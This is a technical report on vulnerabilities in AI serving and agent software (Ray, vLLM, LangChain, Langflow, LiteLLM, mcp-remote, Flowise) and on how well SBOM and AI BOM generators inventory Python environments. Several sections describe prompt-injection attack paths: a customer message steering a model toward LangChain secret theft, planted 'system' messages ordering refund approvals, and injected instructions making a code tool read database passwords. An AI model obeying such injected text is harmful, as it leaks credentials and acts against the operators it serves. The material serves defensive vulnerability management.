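Searching for vulnerabilities in the shared library would not have helped the retailer. ZeroMQ's Python package works as its makers intended, so the CVEs are under the names of the projects that misused it. An inventory with the package in it shows only that a project could contain the pattern. (Copied source code causes a further problem, because it may not appear in an inventory at all.)

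### Ray's missing login

Ray's Jobs API accepts commands from users and runs them on the cluster. For years it had no login. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), which reproduces a Ray advisory, calls this a "longstanding decision" by the development team.

Researchers disclosed Ray's missing login in November 2023 as CVE-2023-48022, and Anyscale, the company that leads Ray's development, disputed the report. The CVE record includes Anyscale's response that Ray's documentation tells users to run it only inside a strictly controlled network. The Jobs API is designed to run commands that users submit, so Anyscale considered operators responsible for keeping strangers from reaching it. Anyscale fixed four other flaws from the same round of reports and planned to add a login later as an extra layer of defense.

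In March 2024 Oligo described a campaign it called ShadowRay, in which attackers had spent about seven months taking over Ray clusters that were open to the internet. They stole passwords and access keys, and used the clusters' expensive hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Anyscale then released a tool that lets users check whether their clusters' ports are open. In November 2025 Oligo reported a second campaign, in which malware spread from one Ray cluster to the next.

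Anyscale had a good case that Ray did what its makers promised, but the attacks show that this test is a poor guide to danger, since many operators had evidently not built the closed network that the documentation required. The dispute also made the problem less visible, because some security scanners leave out disputed records. This record names only Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, so a search by version may well miss the retailer's ray 2.51.0, which has the same API without a login.

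### A web page that reaches Ray

A developer who tries out Ray on a laptop normally runs it on localhost, where no other machine can connect. Ray's developers knew that a web browser on the same laptop could, and tried to block browsers. The advisory for CVE-2025-62593 describes how a malicious web page could get around this:

1. The developer opens the page, or a page with a malicious advertisement, in Firefox or Safari. The page's script may normally exchange data freely only with the site it came from, which the browser identifies by name.
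2. The attacker changes the internet's address records so that the site's name now points to the developer's own computer. This trick is called DNS rebinding. The browser sees the same name and lets the script continue.
3. The script sends a request to Ray. Ray rejects requests whose User-Agent header, a line identifying the sending program, starts with "Mozilla", as browsers' headers normally do. Firefox and Safari let the script change that line, so the request gets through.
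4. The Jobs API, which has no login, runs the attacker's command.

Unlike the missing login, this was clearly a vulnerability, because Ray had a defense against browsers that didn't work. Ray's developers fixed it in version 2.52.0. OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) gives it a score of 9.4, while Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* rates it Important, one step below Critical, because a user has to visit the page. In August 2026, about nine months after the fix became public, CISA reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw and gave US federal agencies three days to fix it, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026).

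The retailer's ray 2.51.0 is one release before the fix. Its engineers probably have the same version on the laptops they use to browse the web, so they might still be exposed if the company delays the upgrade because nobody browses on its training machines. A bill of materials for the training environment wouldn't normally include those laptops. SC Media adds that attackers can also use the flaw against Ray installations on neighboring machines, so they may be able to reach the cluster through one engineer's browser.

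Version 2.52.0 also introduced an optional login that uses a secret token. Upgrading fixes the browser check, but closing the older vulnerability also requires the login to be on.

LMCache's default of localhost is probably safer than Ray's was. Browsers send HTTP requests and ZeroMQ sockets use a different protocol, so a web page would have trouble sending LMCache a valid message. Other programs on the same machine could still do so easily.

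### Memory exhaustion in vLLM

CVE-2026-116177 lets an attacker crash a vLLM server but not take it over. The flaw is in vLLM's code for Nemotron-VL, a family of NVIDIA models that accept images as well as text. Python's usual image library limits the number of pixels in a picture to guard against small files that unpack into enormous images. When vLLM prepares a Nemotron-VL model, it changes that limit for the whole program. An attacker can then send an image that fills the server's memory and crashes it, as Ferris (2026) explains in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*.

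The flaw affects vLLM releases from 0.10.2 onward and was fixed in 0.25.0. Ferris wrote on 26 October that vLLM had patched it that week, but the fix was at least two months old by then, because a record published on 13 August already mentions the later version 0.26.0. Anyone who had kept up with releases was protected before the flaw had a public number.

The retailer's vllm 0.24.0 is in the affected range, but if the assistant's model handles only text, the faulty code should never run and the match is harmless. An ordinary software inventory isn't enough to check this because it doesn't include the model. An AI BOM is enough if its entry for the retailer's adapted model includes the model family it came from, since a name like "support-assistant-v3" doesn't identify the family.

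The other vLLM flaw that affects this version, CVE-2026-73559, has a similar effect but doesn't depend on the model. vLLM doesn't limit the number of prompts in a single request and sets aside resources for each one, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73559* (2026). The attacker needs access to the API, so in the retailer's case they would have to get onto the company network or make the agent send such a request.

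Ferris observes that many companies put vLLM on an internal port and rely on the application in front of it to check logins. This setup protects less well against malicious images. Suppose the retailer switched to a Nemotron-VL model so that customers could send photos of damaged goods. The application would check that a customer had logged in and then pass the photo to vLLM, so a malicious image could arrive from a trusted machine over a trusted network. A firewall would not stop it, but a size limit in the application might.

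### Recording how the software runs

A package's name and version are the same in a safe deployment and an exposed one. To tell the two deployments apart, the retailer would have to record several facts about how it runs the software, starting with the mode. For LMCache or SGLang, the start-up command usually shows which features are on.

Exposure can also depend on optional components. vLLM can use Mooncake, a separate tool for moving cached data between machines, and two advisories from 2025 concern unsafe deserialization in that integration. Deployments without Mooncake are not vulnerable, according to OSV's *GHSA-hj4w-hm2g-p6w5* (2025). Python packages can also have extras, which are groups of additional dependencies that a developer requests at installation. Ray's installation guide offers a small basic package and a "default" extra that adds the dashboard. An inventory lists both as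 the same version of ray, though the additional packages may show that the extra was installed.

Severity scores can't replace this information, because the people who assign them have to guess at a typical deployment. The earlier Mooncake flaw, in OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025), has a score of 9.0, on the assumption that the attacker is on a neighboring network and already has some access. The later flaw has a score of 10.0, on the assumption that the attacker can be anywhere and needs no prior access. At the retailer, exposure to both flaws would depend on the same firewall.

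The account each service runs under determines how much an attacker gains. Container settings normally include the account, so it is among the easier facts to collect.

Open ports are harder to track because a configuration file can be misleading. One vLLM component for passing cached data between machines let the operator specify a private address. It relied on a PyTorch feature called TCPStore, which listened on all addresses and used the specified one only for outgoing connections. Attackers could therefore send pickles to a socket the operator believed was private. According to OSV's *GHSA-hjq4-87xh-g4fv*, PyTorch's developers received a private report about this and decided the behavior was intentional. vLLM's maintainers added a workaround. An inventory built from the configuration would have listed the private address. For an accurate inventory, the retailer would have to check which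 ports are open on the running machine, and check again whenever the deployment changes.

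## Flaws in LangChain and other agent SDKs

A firewall can keep strangers away from a serving engine, but a customer-support agent has to accept their messages. Anyone whose text reaches the model can influence its reply, so the reply deserves no more trust than those messages. Developers easily forget this because the reply comes from the company's own model over the company's own network.

Prompt injection gives attackers a way to reach ordinary software flaws. If an SDK inserts part of a model's reply into a database query without checking it, an attacker can ask the model to write the same harmful text they would type into a form on a normal website. Tokarev (2026), in *LangDrained*, a report for the security company Cyera, advises developers to treat everything a model produces as untrusted input.

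### Early code-execution flaws in LangChain

The first well-known examples date from 2023. Language models were bad at arithmetic, so LangChain offered a component called LLMMathChain. It prompted the model to turn a question into Python and then ran the result with exec, Python's function for running text as code. A user could get the model to write Python that did something other than arithmetic, and LangChain would run it. CVE-2023-29374 covers this flaw in versions up to 0.0.131. The developers switched to numexpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions, but numexpr passed its input to a similar Python function, which led to another CVE.

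A second component, PALChain, answered word problems by having the model write a short program. After CVE-2023-36258, LangChain added checks that rejected dangerous-looking code. CVE-2023-44467, recorded a few months later, describes a bypass that used a Python import function the checks did not block.

These components ran the model's text on purpose, so anyone who read their source code could see the danger. The best-known LangChain flaw since then was in code that was never supposed to run model output.

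### CVE-2025-68664

LangChain often saves its objects, such as chat messages and prompt templates, and rebuilds them later. The function dumps() saves an object as text, and dumpd() saves it as a Python dictionary, a set of labeled values. The functions loads() and load() turn the saved data back into objects. In the saved form, each LangChain object is a dictionary with a special label, "lc". The loader builds an object from a dictionary that has this label and treats any other dictionary as ordinary data.

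This works only if ordinary data never contains the label. Programs that save data in such a format normally ensure this by escaping, or altering, any ordinary data that looks like a special marker, so that the loader can tell the two apart. LangChain's dumps() and dumpd() instead copied ordinary dictionaries unchanged, including any that had an "lc" label.

GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), a copy of LangChain's own advisory, describes how an attacker could use the gap. Applied to a support agent, the attack goes like this:

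1. A customer's message contains an injected instruction, and the model's reply includes a dictionary with an "lc" label. The dictionary ends up in additional_kwargs or response_metadata, two fields that hold extra information about a reply.
2. A LangChain feature that streams replies or keeps the conversation history saves the reply, copying the dictionary unchanged.
3. LangChain loads the saved reply. The loader finds the label and takes the dictionary for one of LangChain's own objects.
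4. The loader builds whatever object the dictionary describes, using values that the attacker chose.

The developer may never have called any of the four functions, because LangChain calls them internally. Even a developer who does call them has little reason to suspect a problem, since the application is only loading data it saved itself.

Step 1 is the least certain. The advisory describes the model's reply as the most common route, but its demonstration puts the harmful dictionary into the data directly instead of getting a model to write it. The security company Cyata (2025), whose researcher reported the flaw, withheld a ready-made exploit to give other companies time to upgrade. How easily a model's output can reach those two fields probably depends on the model provider and the code that connects it to LangChain.

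#### What an attacker could steal

Saved LangChain objects can contain placeholders for secrets, so that passwords and keys don't have to be in the saved data. The loader replaces each placeholder with the real value. The secrets_from_env setting, which was on by default, let the loader look for that value in the program's environment variables, which the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Developers commonly keep API keys there. An attacker who got a placeholder into the data could therefore name any environment variable and have LangChain fill in its value.

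The attacker then had to retrieve the value. The simplest way was for the application to send it back, for instance by including the rebuilt message in a conversation the attacker could read.

Cyata also found a way to steal secrets even if the attacker saw no replies. Besides loading secrets, the loader could create objects from an approved list of classes. Most of these objects do nothing harmful when created, but the one that connects LangChain to Amazon's model service immediately contacts a server. An attacker could choose the server and have a secret included in the request.

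That class is in a separate package, langchain-aws, so this route presumably requires that package to be installed. LangChain's advisory lists only three of LangChain's own packages as approved, but Cyata reports that the approved list also included the packages for Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. If Cyata is right, the harm depends partly on which add-on packages a team has installed alongside langchain-core.

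Turning secrets_from_env off would have protected the environment variables, but the attacker could still have created objects from the approved list, some of which open files or make network connections.

#### Whether the flaw allows code execution

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* states that the LangChain flaw lets remote attackers run arbitrary code. LangChain's advisory describes stolen secrets and unwanted objects, and mentions code execution only in a warning about templates.

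The warning concerns Jinja2, a template language that LangChain can use for prompts. A Jinja2 template can contain instructions as well as text, and filling one in can run Python code. An attacker could get the loader to create a prompt object with a malicious template, but the code runs only if the application later fills in that template. Cyata looked for a way to run code through loads() alone and found none, though its researcher suspected one might exist.

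Cyata's account is the most convincing of the three because it identifies the extra step. Red Hat's severity score also fits poorly with its own description. It rates the harm to integrity as low and to availability as none, yet an attacker who could run any code could alter the application's data or shut it down. (Red Hat's total is 9.3 and NVD's is 8.2 only because they disagree about whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component.) For the retailer, whether an attacker can run code inside the agent may not matter much, because a stolen key to the order database could do as much harm.

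#### The fix

LangChain fixed the flaw in langchain-core 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. The saving functions now wrap any ordinary dictionary that has an "lc" label, so the loader treats it as data. In these releases, the loader also accepts fewer classes by default, rejects Jinja2 templates, and reads secrets from environment variables only if the developer enables this.

The retailer's agent uses langchain-core 0.3.80, the last 0.3 release with the flaw. Whether an attacker can exploit the flaw depends on which LangChain features the agent uses. The advisory lists twelve risky patterns, including some common ways to stream replies, keep message history and load cached answers. The version of a feature can also matter, since version 1 of the streaming function astream_events is vulnerable and version 2 is not. An engineer could search the agent's code for the twelve patterns, but Cyata warns that a quick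 review could easily miss one.

Upgrading to 0.3.81 is safer. Although it is only one release away, LangChain describes its stricter defaults as breaking changes for some users. Code that loads the retailer's own classes might stop working until an engineer adds them to the approved list.

#### The JavaScript version

LangChain's JavaScript library had the same flaw in its toJSON() method. GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction* (2025) covers it as CVE-2025-68665. An attacker could again steal environment variables, because the JavaScript loader also read them by default. The attacker could create only classes that the developer had made available to the loader, which limited the harm somewhat.

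Versions 0.3.80 and 1.1.8 of the JavaScript package @langchain/core contain the fix. The retailer's Python package, langchain-core, is also at version 0.3.80, but it is vulnerable. Someone who reads the JavaScript advisory by mistake could conclude that the agent is already safe.

### Later flaws in LangChain and LangGraph

Tokarev described three vulnerabilities in March 2026, including CVE-2025-68664. In its advisory, LangChain credits Cyata's researcher with finding the missing escape and names Tokarev among those whose findings led to the stricter defaults. An attacker can exploit the other two vulnerabilities without tricking a model.

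CVE-2026-34070 is a flaw in LangChain's functions for loading prompts from configuration files. A configuration can contain the prompt's examples or name another file that contains them. LangChain opened whichever file the configuration named, without checking that it was in the expected folder. On a website where users share prompts, an attacker could publish a useful-looking one that names a file of passwords on the server. LangChain would then read that file and put its contents into the prompt.

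The functions read only a few file types, such as JSON and YAML, but Tokarev points out that software commonly stores credentials in those formats. The flaw shouldn't matter to the retailer if its engineers write all the prompts themselves.

CVE-2025-67644 is a flaw in LangGraph, a companion library for agents that need to remember what they have done. LangGraph can save each step of a conversation in a database and search the steps by labels such as the user's name. The SQLite version handled the values in a search safely but pasted the label names straight into the database query. If an application let users choose those names, one user could write a name that changed the query and returned everybody's conversations. The flaw was public by March, and LangGraph's developers had fixed it the previous December. The fix is in version 3.0.1 of a separate package, langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite,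 so upgrading langchain-core does not fix the flaw.

In May 2026, LangChain had to revisit its handling of the "lc" label because of two problems, which GitHub's *LangChain vulnerable to unsafe deserialization of attacker-controlled objects* (2026) describes under CVE-2026-44843. Some older parts of LangChain still set the loader to accept every class on its full approved list, instead of using the shorter default introduced in December. A mistake in the check for secret placeholders also let some harmful dictionaries bypass the new escaping.

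An attacker could use these problems to plant false messages in an agent's stored history. The retailer's agent might then read a "system" message, apparently from its developers, with an instruction to approve all refunds. Because the message would stay in the history, it could also influence later replies.

This flaw is harder to exploit than the December one. The application must accept structured data from users, such as JSON, pass it to LangChain without converting it to plain text, and use one of the older features. If the retailer's website accepts customer messages only as plain text, the agent is unlikely to be exposed. As part of the fix, the maintainers decided to retire three of the older features.

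| Flaw in langchain-core | Fixed in the 0.3 series | Fixed in the 1.x series |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68664: missing escape | 0.3.81 | 1.2.5 |
| CVE-2026-34070: unchecked file names | Tokarev names no fix | 1.2.22 |
| CVE-2026-44843: incomplete escape and broad class lists | 0.3.85 | 1.3.3 |

The retailer's version predates every fix in the table. The one-release upgrade to 0.3.81 would have been the right response in December 2025, but by May 2026 it was no longer enough. Version 1.2.22, which Tokarev recommended in March, also had the May flaw.

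### Langflow

Langflow is a web application for building agents. Users connect boxes on a screen, and each box contains Python code they can edit, so anyone with an account can run code on the server by design. The login is the main protection, and most of Langflow's serious vulnerabilities have let attackers bypass it.

Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, explains how CVE-2025-3248 let people without an account run code in Langflow. When a user edits the code in a box, Langflow checks that it is valid, partly by running each function definition. In Python, running a definition makes the function available for later use without running the instructions inside it. But Python immediately evaluates some expressions in the definition, such as default values for the function's inputs. An attacker could put harmful code in one of those expressions, and Langflow would run it during the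 check.

The check was at a web address that anyone could use without logging in. Langflow fixed this in version 1.3.0 by requiring a login. The check still ran code, which was acceptable if only people with accounts could use it, because they could run code anyway. More than 500 Langflow servers were open to the internet when Sunkavally wrote.

In January 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) disclosed CVE-2026-0768, which also lets an attacker run code through the same check without logging in. Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes researchers' findings to software makers, had reported the flaw the previous July and asked twice for news of a fix. It published the advisory before a fix was available and recommended only restricting who could reach Langflow.

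Langflow's auto-login feature is a likely reason a stranger could still reach a check that had required a login since 1.3.0, though the sources don't explain how this was possible. Auto-login was on by default and gave any visitor an administrator's session. Trent (2026) reports in *MCP as the New Attack Surface* that earlier fixes had shortened these sessions without stopping Langflow from issuing them. Indusface, a security vendor, recommends turning auto-login off to defend against CVE-2026-0768.

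It is also unclear which versions have the flaw. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) lists every version up to 1.4.2 as affected, while the CVE record, in GCVE's *Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), lists only 1.4.2. Neither source shows that 1.4.3 is safe, and Indusface says nobody has publicly confirmed a reliable fixed version. According to the security company Resecurity, a related flaw in the same check, CVE-2026-0770, affects releases through 1.7.3, so a team that upgraded only to 1.4.3 would still have been vulnerable.

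Attackers began using CVE-2026-0768 in August 2026, more than seven months after its disclosure, to search servers for environment variables and keys. According to SecurityWeek, the research firm VulnCheck knew of only one Langflow flaw that attackers had exploited before 2026 and counted eleven more during the year. Servers for building agents are attractive targets because they often hold keys to several other systems.

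In October 2026 IBM, which backs Langflow, announced two more flaws, affecting versions 1.0.0 through 1.12.8. The first, CVE-2026-93680, was auto-login itself. An attacker could use the session it provided to exploit the second, CVE-2026-110186, by creating an agent containing Python code and having the server run it. The attack went through Langflow's interface for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools. Version 1.13.0 fixes both flaws and turns auto-login off by default. Trent warns administrators to set up password logins before upgrading, because those who relied on auto-login could lock themselves out.

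### LiteLLM and mcp-remote

LiteLLM is a gateway between applications and model providers. An application sends requests in one format, and LiteLLM forwards them to whichever provider the company has chosen, so the gateway usually holds the keys for all of them. CVE-2026-35029 let any logged-in user change the gateway's configuration. The server checked that the user had logged in but not that the user was an administrator. Since the configuration can name Python code for the gateway to run, an attacker with an ordinary account could take over the server. LiteLLM's developers added the missing check in 1.83.0. (In March 2026 attackers also put malicious code into LiteLLM releases on PyPI, which is a separate problem.)

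With mcp-remote, the untrusted text comes from another company's server. Some AI applications can use only MCP tools that run on the same computer, and mcp-remote lets them use remote ones. If a remote server requires a login, it sends the address of its login page, and mcp-remote opens that address in the user's browser. It did this by passing the address to the operating system without checking it properly, so a malicious server could send text that the operating system would treat partly as a command.

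JFrog disclosed this flaw in July 2025 as CVE-2025-6514. It affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 fixes it. An attacker could run any command on Windows but had less control on macOS and Linux. The attacker could also exploit the flaw by intercepting an unencrypted connection to a legitimate server.

This package comes from npm, the main public repository for JavaScript, so a search of the retailer's Python packages would not find it. Developers often start it from the settings file of an AI application on their own laptops, and it may not appear in any project's list of dependencies.

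### When an agent has a tool that runs code

Suppose the retailer's engineers give the assistant a tool that runs Python so it can add up refunds correctly. A customer then hides an instruction in a complaint, the model writes code that reads the password to the order database, and the tool runs the code. It isn't obvious whether the flaw is in the model, the SDK or the retailer's application.

The model followed a stranger's instruction, and no patch would make it reliably refuse such instructions. The SDK ran the code the model generated, as its documentation describes. The retailer created the danger by letting anyone who can send a message influence a tool with access to passwords. Of the three, only the retailer can remove the danger soon. Its engineers could replace the tool with a simple calculator, or run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no passwords and no network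 connection.

LangChain's security policy took much the same view in 2025. It excluded tools from the project's bug bounty, which pays researchers for reporting flaws, because tools act on the outside world by design and developers are responsible for how they use them. It also excluded the experimental package and, in most cases, code whose documentation already carries a security warning. A flaw in excluded code can still be a vulnerability, even if the bounty doesn't pay for reporting it. The policy sensibly told developers to give agents as few permissions as possible and to assume that a model might use every permission it has.

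Sunkavally applies similar reasoning to Langflow, calling four of its earlier CVEs "questionable" because they seem to assume that the attacker already has an account or that the server has no login. In either case, the attacker can run code without exploiting a flaw. CVE-2025-3248 was different because it let attackers bypass a login that the administrator had turned on.

The researchers who study LangChain are less willing to leave so much to developers. Cyata doubts that developers know which data in an AI application they can trust. Tokarev adds that many organizations don't know they use LangChain, because another package brought it in. Those organizations can hardly follow LangChain's security advice. Cyata and Cyera benefit from this argument because they sell products that help companies find such software, but it is a fair objection to a policy that relies on developers having read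 the warnings.

Whether this counts as a flaw in the SDK also depends on whether the developer knew that the component would run code. A tool called a Python interpreter makes that clear in its name. But developers who added LLMMathChain for arithmetic in early 2023 unknowingly gave strangers a way to run code, which was a flaw in LangChain.

Components that try to filter the model's code are harder to judge. Flowise, another tool for building agents, has one that answers questions about spreadsheets by having a model write Python. Flowise checks the code against a list of forbidden patterns before running it. According to BugsToday's *Flowise Turns Prompt Injection Into RCE. The CSV Agent Is the Weapon* (2026), an attacker could use prompt injection to get the model to write code that passed this check and then ran on the server without a proper sandbox. Version 3.1.3 fixes the flaw, CVE-2026-70477.

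The CVE seems justified even though the component is meant to run Python. By including the check, Flowise's developers implied that dangerous code would not get through, and users could reasonably rely on that. A list of forbidden patterns is a weak defense because Python offers so many ways to do the same thing, as LangChain's developers learned with PALChain. A sandbox protects better because it limits what the code can do even when the check misses something.

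CVE-2025-68664 is an easier case because it needs no code-running tool, so even an agent that could only chat might have leaked its keys. LangChain paid Cyata's researcher a $4,000 bounty, the largest in the project's history.

The retailer's Python tool won't appear in any vulnerability database, and neither will an unsafe loading call in the retailer's own scripts. Even if the engineers upgraded langchain-core until a search found no known vulnerabilities, a customer could still try to get the assistant to run code.

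## Which software the inventory should list, and how the list is made

The retailer needs a list of the software it runs before it can look up torch, ray or langchain-core in a vulnerability database. Any Python project has several such lists, and their contents often differ.

### Four lists of packages

The list of a program's software depends on the step at which it is made. Developers write down the packages they want. An installer chooses exact versions of those packages and everything they depend on, then puts the files into an environment. The program loads some of those files when it runs.

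| List | How to get it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | Read requirements.txt or pyproject.toml, the files in which developers name the packages they want | Most transitive dependencies, and often the exact versions |
| Resolved | Read the lock file | Anything that people install without updating the lock file |
| Installed | Scan the environment or container | Libraries hidden inside packages, copied code, and code that arrives later |
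| Loaded | Observe the running process | Anything the process did not load during the observation |

Suppose the retailer's training project has a requirements file with three lines: "torch<2.6", "scikit-learn" and "ray[default]==2.51.0". This declared list gives an exact version only for ray and leaves out NumPy, which scikit-learn requires.

An engineer could get a resolved list by running an installer to select versions. Today it would select torch 2.5.1, the last release before 2.6, and a recent scikit-learn. But the training environment still contains scikit-learn 1.4.1.post1, which somebody installed in early 2024, because pip normally keeps an installed package if it satisfies the requirements file.

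That old version has CVE-2024-5206, the flaw that keeps discarded words in saved models. If the retailer built its inventory by resolving the requirements file today, the inventory would list a fixed version, and a vulnerability search would wrongly show the environment as unaffected. A scan of the installed packages would find the flaw.

The list of packages a program loads is shorter than the list of packages installed. A job that trains the ticket classifier loads scikit-learn and NumPy but may never load torch. The loaded list can help engineers decide whether a flaw matters, but it makes a poor inventory because the next job may load something else. An attacker can also change what a program loads by using a malicious pickle, which can import any package in the environment, including ones the application never uses.

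Official definitions do not settle which software an inventory should list. *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane et al., 2026) compares several definitions of a component and finds that they conflict. By the paper's reading, code that a program loads while running counts as a component for Germany's cybersecurity agency, but not under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The paper proposes counting any outside code that the maker ships in executable form or that the product executes at run time, since either can introduce a vulnerability.

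By that test, the retailer should start from the installed list and add any code that arrives later. A package that appears only in a requirements file would not count. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes a Java test for inventory tools that makes the same distinction, with separate cases for components that are in the product, those that are in it but unused, and those that developers declared but never included.

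### How tools make the lists

Most inventories come from programs called SBOM generators. *SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem* (Cofano, Benedetti and Dell'Amico, 2024) divides these into static and dynamic tools. Static tools, including the popular open-source generators Syft and Trivy, read a project's files without running anything. This is fast and safe, but static tools can't reliably determine a version that the files don't contain.

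A dynamic tool finds the missing versions by imitating an installation. The generator cdxgen can create a temporary environment, install the project's packages there and list what was installed. ORT queries PyPI. Microsoft's SBOM Tool runs pip and collects pip's report of the selected packages.

A dynamic tool's result depends on when it runs. If a developer named a package without a version, the tool will probably report the newest release, even if the company installed the project a year ago. Dynamic tools can also be dangerous, because some packages run their own code during installation. ORT's documentation warns about this, and Reichmann and colleagues report that a user's complaint about this behavior in cdxgen led to a CVE. Companies often run generators on build servers that hold passwords, so it is safer to use dynamic tools only on projects they trust.

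A lock file avoids the timing problem because it records the versions chosen on a particular day. But Poetry, Pipenv and PDM, three tools for managing Python projects, each use their own format, and Cofano and colleagues found that generators ignored formats they did not support. Python's developers agreed on a common format, pylock.toml, in 2025, but older projects will take time to adopt it. A lock file also goes out of date when an engineer adds a package to the environment by hand.

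Listing what is installed is simpler, because each installed Python package has a metadata folder with its name and version. The command "pip freeze" prints most of these names and versions. A container scanner reads the same folders inside a container image, the packaged file system from which a container starts. It also reads the operating system's package records, so it can find libraries that pip did not install.

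An engineer has to inspect a program while it runs to see what it has loaded. Python keeps a table of imported modules, and Linux shows which library files a process has mapped into memory. vLLM can run as several processes, so the engineer may need to check each one. An agent may load some modules only when a customer asks an unusual question, so a short inspection can miss them.

### Tests on Python projects

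Cofano and colleagues built twelve small Python projects with the same six dependencies but different combinations of packaging tools. They ran four generators on each, producing 48 SBOMs that differed considerably. Syft and Trivy left out packages with no stated version. When a developer had given a range, Syft filled in a guess, recording "version 3.5 or later" as exactly 3.5. One project listed its dependencies only in pyproject.toml, and most of the generators did not read that file and listed no dependencies.

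Benedetti, Cofano and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python*, studied 1,000 packages from PyPI. They installed each one and compared the dependencies it brought in with those listed in SBOMs from five generators. On average, 75% of the dependencies in the SBOMs were not installed. Project folders often contain dependency files that the installer ignores, and the generators read those too.

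These extra entries led to false alarms. Using SBOMs from cdxgen, the best of the five, a vulnerability scanner reported 978 vulnerabilities that the installed packages did not have and missed five that they did have. The researchers then extended pip to produce SBOMs, which reduced the false alarms to 47 and the misses to three. This comparison favors their tool, because they also used pip to establish the correct answers. But most users install packages with pip, so its choices are a sensible standard.

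Python results remained poor in later tests. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) checked the dependency files and import statements of 100 Python repositories by hand and found 660 packages, 74.4% of which had no exact version. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes et al., 2026) instead installed the dependencies of 200 Python repositories and used pip freeze to get the correct list.

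| Generator | Packages found, Wang and colleagues | Packages found, Bhuiyan and colleagues | Listed packages that were correct, Bhuiyan and colleagues | Correct versions among packages found, Bhuiyan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 58.5% | 57.3% | 33.7% | 21.6% |
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 24.4% | 66.4% | 44.4% | 69.8% |
| Syft | 12.4% | 34.1% | 13.2% | 31.0% |
| Trivy | Not tested | 32.3% | 20.3% | 27.4% |
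| cdxgen | 43.0% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| ORT | 16.9% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

(GitHub's figure from Wang and colleagues covers only 36 repositories, since its generator works only where the owner has turned on a feature called the dependency graph.)

Microsoft's tool came first among four in Bhuiyan and colleagues' test and a distant third in Wang and colleagues' test. The tests used different repositories and releases, but a likely reason for the difference is that they measured the tools against different lists. Bhuiyan and colleagues listed what pip would install, including exact versions, which gave Microsoft's tool an advantage because it queries pip. Wang and colleagues listed the packages a person could find in the project, and they marked a tool as wrong if it supplied a version when the developers had given none. A company comparing accuracy figures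 should first check which list the researchers counted as correct.

Some of the errors occur because Python developers don't specify package versions. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined 9,575 Python entries that had no version in GitHub's SBOMs, and in 62% of cases the requirements file had no version either. GitHub's generator did much better on JavaScript projects with lock files, where it found 86.7% of packages and gave the right version for 90.4% of those.

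Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, argue that researchers should always give SBOM generators lock files. They ran Syft and Trivy on 65 Python lock files containing 1,997 dependencies, and both tools listed every dependency with the correct version.

The researchers took the correct answers from the lock files themselves, so the result shows that the two tools can read a lock file, but the environment may contain different software. Only 23 of the 243 Python repositories had a lock file, and the researchers could generate one for just 42 of the other 220. They attribute most of the failures to the variety of Python's build tools and expect that developers could create many of the missing files by choosing a suitable tool for each project.

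Different generators also list different packages for the same software. Wang and colleagues found that the lists from two tools matched on about 10% of Python packages on average in October 2024, and on about 8% a year later. Tools' lists also matched those from their own versions of the year before on only 47% of packages. If the retailer upgrades its generator, dozens of packages may appear on the list or vanish from it even though nobody has changed the software.

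An empty SBOM can be especially misleading, because an automated search of it will find no vulnerabilities and a busy engineer may conclude that the software has no known ones. Reichmann and colleagues saw ORT stop with an error when it could not find a file it needed, while other tools tended to produce an SBOM with no components.

All these tests began with source code, so they measure how well tools reconstruct an environment from a project's files. The retailer can avoid most of that difficulty by scanning its existing environments, where every installed package has an exact version.

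### Tests of AI BOM generators

Generators made specifically for AI mostly document models. The largest test is *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), which ran a generator from the security organization OWASP on 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The generator scores each AI BOM for completeness, and the average was 54.31 out of 100. Information copied from model cards was especially sparse, and only 39% of the AI BOMs named a dataset.

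Even a perfect score would not help the retailer find a vulnerable package. The score covers the format of the AI BOM, the model's identity, its documentation and links to other sources. None of its five categories lists software packages, so a model could score 100 even if its AI BOM doesn't list torch.

Other tests have been small. *AIGen* (2026) presents a generator that collects data from MLflow, a program for logging training runs, and uses a language model to write the descriptions. Its developers tried it on eight projects and rated 91% of the 124 resulting fields as perfect or good. A language model may be useful for summarizing a dataset, but it is better to copy package versions directly from the environment. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) reports a trial at a large software company in which automated collection from websites and APIs filled 40% of the fields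 for models made by other organizations.

A third kind of tool searches a company's code for signs of AI. Trusera's *AI-BOM*, for example, looks for agent SDKs, model names, API keys and the addresses of hosted models, mostly by matching text patterns. It can find projects the security team did not know about. But the sample output in its documentation gives one library's version as "1.x", which is too vague to compare with a vulnerability's range of affected versions. According to Trusera's comparison table, the tool does not scan for CVEs or operating-system packages, and the company recommends using it alongside ordinary scanners such as Trivy and Syft.

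The retailer will therefore need at least an ordinary software scanner to list the packages and an AI BOM generator to describe the model.

### Separate inventories for each environment

The retailer's training, serving and agent environments should each have their own inventory. In a single flat list, torch would appear twice, as 2.5.1 and as a much newer version, with nothing to show where each copy was installed. An engineer alerted to a vulnerability in the older version would not know which machines to fix. A tool that removed duplicates by name might also drop the older, vulnerable copy from the list.

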